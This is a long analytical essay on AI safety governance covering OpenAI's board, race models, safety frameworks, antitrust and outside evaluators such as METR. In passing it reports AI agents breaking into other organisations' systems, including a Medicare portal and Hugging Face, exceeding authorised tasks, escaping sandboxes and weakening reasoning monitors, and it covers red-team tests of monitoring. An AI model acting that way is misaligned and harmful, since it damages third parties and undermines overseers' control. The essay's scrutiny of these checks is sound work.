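The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but it failed because the people it needed would not accept the decision. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), Altman agreed with critics that the board's power to fire him had not quite worked in practice and called that a governance failure. The directors' duty to put safety first was at least as strong then as it is now, so better legal wording alone would not have changed the outcome.

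A board might still be able to remove Altman. In 2023 the directors surprised employees and barely explained themselves, and the crisis put an upcoming staff share sale at risk. Altman also said at Davos that the board had become too small and lacked experience. A larger board that published strong evidence of a safety problem might keep the staff's support. Employees could even demand action themselves, although the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made some of them more cautious.

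Stopping a model is also much easier than removing a chief executive, because staff can accept a month's delay without feeling that their company is about to collapse. The committee's two delays are therefore better evidence about ordinary safety decisions than the events of 2023. A long and expensive halt that Altman opposed would be harder. The committee could order it, but if he refused to comply, the directors would probably have to threaten to dismiss him, and everybody would remember what happened when the board dismissed him in 2023.

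### From "no one person" to "we"

In June 2023, five months before his dismissal, Altman said that the board could fire him and that he had no shares with extra votes, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He added that "you should not trust one company and certainly not one person", because control of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole.

He used the words "Trust us" for a different purpose on 16 November 2023, the day before the board fired him. He was asking people to believe a warning, which was a reason to put outsiders in charge. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him summarising the industry's message to governments as "Trust us, this is going to get really powerful and really scary." He added that governments would have to regulate it later.

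Two months later, at Davos, Altman made much the same remark about fear as he did at Dreamforce, and Benioff was on stage with him both times. He said it was "good that people are afraid of the downsides", and sympathised with those who ask of companies like his, "why is our future in their hands?" He thought the companies had to find a way to get society's input, including on how safe is safe enough. By September 2025 he was putting more emphasis on his own role. He told Carlson that he and the board made the final decisions on the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, and that he was the person to hold accountable for those rules.

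The 2023 and 2026 statements are compatible if "we" at Dreamforce meant institutions that can overrule their leaders. People can trust a hospital without trusting every surgeon, because others can check a surgeon's work and stop him from operating. Altman could also say that he was predicting good conduct, not asking for less oversight, and he has continued to call for regulation. Reading "we" as the whole industry helps less, because although it avoids the warning about trusting one company, having several companies doesn't ensure that they check one another when each answers mainly to itself.

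The reason he gave at Dreamforce for trusting AI companies, that they "feel the magnitude of this", doesn't fit that reconciliation well. In 2023 he had pointed to the board rather than the good character of whoever was in charge. He could have pointed to it again in 2026 by citing the committee's two delays. If OpenAI published the reasons for the delays and said whether Altman had wanted to release those models anyway, people could judge how far trusting the company still means trusting him.

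## The promise not to wait for rivals

Even if everyone at OpenAI agreed that they should delay a model, they would still have to consider what Anthropic and Google might do in the meantime. According to Constantin, Altman said at Dreamforce that a company's safety should not depend on what its rivals might do.

A few days earlier, though, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and might coordinate a pause with other companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). He said it was unclear whether all of them would agree, and his promise not to wait for rivals matters most if some refuse.

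### A race between two firms

A simple game shows what a firm can lose by making such a promise. Two firms compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the careful firm gets 2. Each fast firm also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each firm would lose *L*.

If the rival is careful, a firm gets 5 by being careful and 8 − 0.1*L* by being fast. If the rival is fast, the firm gets 2 − 0.1*L* by being careful and 5 − 0.2*L* by being fast. In both cases, going fast gets the firm 3 more of the prize but subtracts 0.1*L* for the extra risk, so the firm does better by going fast whenever *L* is below 30.

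Both firms therefore go fast, and each gets 5 − 0.2*L*. Each would have got 5 if both had been careful, so racing brings them only the added risk. The table shows the results when *L* is 20.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| Firm A is fast | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both firms are racing and only one becomes careful, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 while its rival's rises from 1 to 6.

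When *L* is above 30, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the promise is in its own interest. Altman told Fortune that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable, which suggests that he considers the loss very large. But fear of disaster doesn't guarantee that a firm will be careful, because it can tell itself that a careless rival would be worse, as Coxon said people at Anthropic do.

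The game so far includes only the two firms. Suppose outsiders would also lose 1,000 in the disaster. With *L* at 20, a firm that goes fast against a careful rival gains 1, the rival loses 5, and outsiders face an expected loss of 100, which neither firm counts when it decides.

Liability law could make AI companies take outsiders' losses into account. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued after Altman's appearance that AI companies have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they face "significant liability" for it, Martin reported. If a fast firm had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own, its extra risk would cost it 102 instead of 2, and it would be careful. However, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the worst disasters that AI researchers discuss would leave nobody alive to file a lawsuit.

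Zuckerberg also wrote that any company that neglects alignment "will fall behind". If he is right, the fast firm would never get its 8. His claim is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but much less so for a rare danger that nobody sees until it happens.

### Races with more companies

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

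Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any of them is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut has raised the risk of disaster by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Their safety level is then *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

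When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams and each minds losing half as much, they take no risk.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if two teams with *e* at 1 know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is only just ahead takes almost no precautions. This fits frontier AI uncomfortably well, since Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on a public ranking in September.

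Neither company abandoned its safeguards over that tie, so the model's result is too extreme. The model assumes a single race with a single winner and doesn't allow the teams to make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy, which lowers the risk in their model, makes agreements harder to reach. They also suggest that teams merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. That looks unlikely now that Anthropic is a public company worth well over $1 trillion.

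A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), gives a rough idea of what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing each company may devote to making AI more capable would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the shared limit.

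In this model, more safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every company had to devote a quarter of its computing to safety research, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing to capability research. The model therefore isn't independent evidence of how fierce the race is. The finding that one company's restraint does less than a rule for all companies is easier to believe, because it depends mainly on rivals still having something to gain by moving faster.

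Restraint may also delay a company less than expected. In the model, a company that halves its capability research finishes only about four months later, because its computing capacity keeps growing. But four months is long enough to lose a lead, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than three months after Astra.

These models have some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence of how executives behave when the danger is real, but the result suggests that Altman's promise will be hardest to keep if OpenAI falls behind.

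### What Anthropic and OpenAI had put in writing

Anthropic once made a promise much like the one Altman called for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework introduced in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. But a footnote added in 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

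In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

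The new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic was leading the race and also considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The promise has some substance, because a company with a comfortable lead can wait without losing it. But when two companies are level, each can say that the other is ahead, so if every company adopted the same rule, perhaps none would ever have to stop.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

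The clause was probably still in force when Altman spoke, since OpenAI was still applying the framework in August. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the clause when it introduced stricter requirements in the autumn.

The reasoning behind such clauses works for some dangers but not others. If a rival already offers an unprotected model that helps people make a biological weapon, a criminal can use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent little. The reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because each badly aligned model adds another chance of it. In the game above, the second fast firm adds as much risk as the first.

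Altman's criticism of conditional promises therefore applies to OpenAI's framework as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI's conduct was closer to his words than its framework was, because the company slowed Astra in August without waiting for Anthropic to do the same.

There is also a good argument for conditions. AI companies compete again with every new model, so each can punish a rival that cheats. Suppose the two firms play the game repeatedly with *L* at 20, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast for good. A firm that cheats gets 6 instead of 5 once, and 1 instead of 5 in every later round. Cheating leaves a firm worse off on average if the chance of each further round is above 20%. A firm that promises to be careful whatever happens gives up this threat, so its rival can get 6 in every round by going fast.

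But punishing a rival in this way puts everyone else at risk, and the threat fails if one round decides everything, as it might with superintelligence. A company could avoid most of this problem by keeping a minimum standard unconditionally and offering to slow down further if others do. This would fit both Altman's remark at Dreamforce and his search for partners.

### Joint standards

OpenAI was already working on common standards with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, described "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Martin reported that Amodei spoke at Dreamforce of "a dialogue with the rest of the industry". On 11 September, Shontell asked Altman why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, though he would not describe private discussions. Oreskovic noted that it was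 unclear whether a pact would mean a slowdown or a halt to certain work, and how anyone would monitor it.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to internal controls and outside audits, and to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

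The accord included companies that Lehane had not named, which matters because a standard rewards any fast rival it leaves out. But it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Its audits could still reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. A speed limit might have been popular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

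### The antitrust obstacle

A limit on speed is also the hardest thing for companies to agree on legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not break this rule, because it has made no agreement. Altman's unconditional promise is therefore the legally safest kind, whereas "we will slow down if you do" can look like an offer to make an agreement.

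Amodei wrote in his essay that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, on 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without waiting for new laws or a waiver from the antitrust rules. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with the other two companies for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers used these statements in a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, which the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.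 They want an injunction and triple damages.

Stan points out that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Altman and Amodei both said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, but neither named a rate, a date or a model to hold back. Companies can work together on standards without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence from inside the companies to prove such an agreement.

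Good motives might not protect the companies if such evidence exists. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to unsafe work. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wrote that this ruling arguably prevents the authorities from weighing a safety benefit against a loss of competition.

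The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests.

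The request for an exemption also met resistance in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The administration's term "moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks. An American waiver would also cover only American law, and according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

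Altman was largely right that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Companies can probably share test methods and warn one another about accidents at little legal risk. A joint speed limit is much riskier, though it would do the most to change the race. A law that set the limit would solve this problem, because companies that obey a statute have not conspired with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, writing that the big developers had already proved that their incentives do not keep the public safe.

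### The Paris Call and China

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a further pact, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

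The alerts could be valuable, because agents at one company may find a way out of a sandbox that would also work at another. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the promises did not cover several of the fastest competitors.

Altman also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while continuing to compete for technological leadership, according to Fortune. In September, neither government had adopted this as policy. By the end of the month, Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety, which could at least give the two countries somewhere to negotiate.

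Rivals can in principle cooperate on safety while competing. In the game, if a rule makes both sides careful, each still gets its 5 and the added risk disappears. But the United States is ahead of China, so a rule that slowed both equally would preserve the American lead. China has little reason to accept that, and the race experiment suggests that whoever is behind will be more tempted to take risks. The United States could offer China something in return, such as access to advanced chips, but Amodei wanted to withhold that access.

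## Outside evaluators and employees as checks on the companies

Any agreement to slow down, whether between companies or countries, depends on someone being able to check whether the parties keep it. Berkowitz reported that on 12 September Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators access to their companies. Outside access matters for Altman's request for trust because a company is safer to rely on if someone who doesn't answer to its chief executive can read its records and publish what they find.

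### What the access covers

An ordinary outside tester gets access to a model shortly before release. The tester can see how the model behaves in tests, but not how the company trained it or what its agents have recently done inside the company. In the Hugging Face case, the important evidence was the agents' transcripts and how staff had handled an alert, and only OpenAI had that evidence.

Anthropic was the first to give evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic gave them company computers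 and a place to work.

Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal incidents that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

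At that volume, six people can check little themselves. If each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 working years to finish. Evaluators therefore have to rely on software, often the company's own, to select what they read. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

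OpenAI had delivered less. On 8 October, three safety researchers it had just dismissed wrote that they still hoped it would keep Altman's promise. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system, and METR published the results on 22 October. But OpenAI does not appear to have announced a standing team like Anthropic's by early December.

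### What evaluators may publish and who pays them

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details, such as facts about training that would help a rival. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's findings depended on it.

Anthropic soon used this power heavily. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, especially for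 a company that wants the race to slow down. METR included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has no model to sell. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on opaque judgement at all. She argues that nobody can yet "verify" a company's claims about loss of control as an auditor verifies accounts, because the science is too young to have a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can argue about what it means.

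METR did publish one conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

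The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets that standard less well. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies formed a joint business group in 2025 to sell Claude to other firms, so it has a commercial reason not to upset Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

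### METR's October review

METR's review of 20 October shows what outsiders can find with much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The reviewers had started before the new arrangement and read only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic removed a great deal under the newer, stronger terms, probably because the later study used far more sensitive material.

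Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from several claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without being detected.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model does try something catastrophic, safeguards such as monitoring will probably stop it.

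METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

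The reason a risk is low matters because capabilities change fast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.1%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

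### What the review implies for OpenAI

METR's verdict of "low" does not apply to OpenAI, which has different models, safeguards and staff, but the review does not show that OpenAI's risk was high either. It does not cover how well OpenAI's new monitoring works, or how much Astra's greater control over its written reasoning weakens that monitoring.

But relying on limited capabilities for safety is a problem for every frontier company. If OpenAI's models were safe in July mostly because they could not do enough damage, that was less reassuring by September, when OpenAI was running an internal model significantly more capable than Astra.

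METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the October test of OpenAI's monitoring, the two outsiders found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had done at Anthropic in March. These results suggest that neither company should rely on monitoring alone to catch a model that is trying to avoid it. They don't show that the monitoring is useless, since the purpose of such a test is to find vulnerabilities.

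### The three dismissals

Evaluators also need employees to help them understand what they are looking at. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak did this as METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him around the start of October, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety case programme. According to the three researchers' letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing". The Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, made the term popular.

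The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October, and OpenAI commented that day. OpenAI made a fuller public statement on 9 October, after the three had published their letter.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and says it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI has not said which policies each person broke or what information was involved. Employers often withhold such details for legal and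 privacy reasons, and a company that holds dangerous models needs staff who keep secrets.

The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each gives a different explanation:

- *Korbak* says OpenAI's head of safety told him, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied in public.
- *Wang* says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.
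- *Balesni* had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

All three also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra might be harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say The Information's article damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies.

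METR's role in the dismissals is disputed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when Fortune asked. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting, unless OpenAI objects to particular information he shared and not to his talking to METR at all.

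OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along. The dismissal may have been fair if Korbak ignored a written rule about what METR could see, but if no such rule existed, OpenAI punished him for guessing wrong. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the rule and its date.

Later coverage did not resolve the dispute. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still gave the same two conflicting accounts, and neither side appears to have published documents that would settle it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That had not happened by then, since METR had published its test of OpenAI's monitoring the day before, although the three weeks of testing may have taken place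 before the dismissals.

Whatever OpenAI's motives were, its remaining safety staff now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. The letter asks the company to put in writing how employees may work with outside groups. That would take OpenAI very little effort and would also help it enforce its confidentiality rules.

### Where legal protection stops

In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Until May of that year, OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

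California's SB 53 protects staff from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause for their concern, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

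The protection has large gaps. It leaves out contractors and most engineers who don't work on risk, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. A worrying near miss may not meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The list of people an employee may tell doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53 would therefore probably do little for Korbak. METR is not a public authority, and answering its questions is not the same as reporting a catastrophic danger. Balesni's conversations with other companies fall short for the same reasons. Wang says she opened an email by mistake, which is not a report of any kind. Any of them might have a claim if an earlier internal warning had contributed to the dismissal, but they don't say so in their letter.

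Other laws protect whistleblowers in particular cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include lying to shareholders about safety. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public in November, but OpenAI is still private. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and sometimes protect people who go to the press. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect employees who report serious AI dangers even if no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

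Someone who wants to speak more freely can resign first, as Coxon did, but then loses sight of what the company does next.

### Checks that a company can withdraw

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties.

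Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison shows the weakness Gyges describes. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and regulators can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR has no comparable powers. Many banks also pay fees towards their own supervision, but this is less of a problem because the fees are compulsory. However, METR publishes its findings, whereas bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential.

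A check that a company can revoke still has value, though Gyges treats it as worthless. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a danger threshold and called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic did not end the arrangement. Ending it would make headlines and harm Anthropic. A revocable check also works well for problems the company itself wants to find, such as the fourth hacking incident.

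These checks work worst when a company wants to keep something quiet, because it can weaken them less conspicuously than by ending them. It can narrow what evaluators may look at, redact the evidence behind their conclusions or make its staff afraid to talk to them. METR's right to disclose redactions addresses the second of these, but the public has no comparable way to learn that employees have stopped answering evaluators' questions.

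OpenAI could make Altman's promise harder to take back by publishing the terms evaluators work under and announcing any change before it takes effect. It has already accepted a similar requirement in its agreement with California, which says its Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the safety committee's authority.

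## Whether AI companies can police themselves

A company can weaken or withdraw most of the checks it has invited, so much depends on whether it has its own reasons to be safe. Supporters of *self-regulation*, rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself without legal compulsion, argue that companies do have such reasons. In the week of Dreamforce, several prominent people explained what they thought those reasons were. Their arguments rely on different mechanisms, and some are stronger than others.

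### Customers who avoid unsafe products

A few hours after Altman spoke, Zuckerberg (2026) argued on X that companies have a strong commercial incentive to align their models because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He expected trust and alignment to become the main features distinguishing companies' agents. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he added that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

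The argument works well for faults that hurt the customer. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose buyers, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

But the market can make AI safe in general only if the people who pay for agents are also the people the agents harm. Zuckerberg wrote of agents misaligned "with them", meaning their users. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending and could not get the data. If a paying customer had set that task and the break-in had worked, the customer would have got a fuller answer and might never have learned how. The victim was a government agency, not a customer. Similarly, an agent that helps a thief break into a bank is aligned with its user but harms the bank.

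Customers also have to be able to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Suppose one agent causes an accident in one run out of 10 million and a rival's agent causes one in every million. A business that does 1,000 runs a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for an accident with the first agent and nearly three years with the second. Most businesses would switch models several times before learning which was safer.

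Finally, some models have no customers. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so no buyer could have punished the company by switching to a competitor. Zuckerberg partly addressed this by saying that Meta would commit the "significant majority" of its computing to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement. A company of Meta's size could keep that promise and still run a very large research programme on the rest.

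### Damages in court

Zuckerberg's other argument, that liability deters harm, better addresses harm to outsiders, because a court can make a company pay people who never bought anything from it. But liability deters enough only if victims find out who harmed them and win their case, and the company is able to pay.

A company can have too little financial incentive to prevent a disaster if the damage would exceed what it could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard saves it at most $1 billion in expected damages, or $500 million if the victims would win only half the time. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a company that counts only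 its own losses will not buy it, even though it is worth five times that much to society.

Liability can fail for much smaller harms too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at around $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Outsiders such as Hugging Face have no contract with the AI company that would limit what they can recover, but they may have to prove carelessness using evidence that the company holds.

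The European Union has removed part of that burden. From 9 December 2026, a directive treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A claimant then has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used solely for work, so it would not have helped a company in Hugging Face's position.

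Liability also reassures the public only if companies accept it. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded it from many claims over serious harm, so this argument is weaker when OpenAI's supporters make it.

### Engineers who stop when they are unsure

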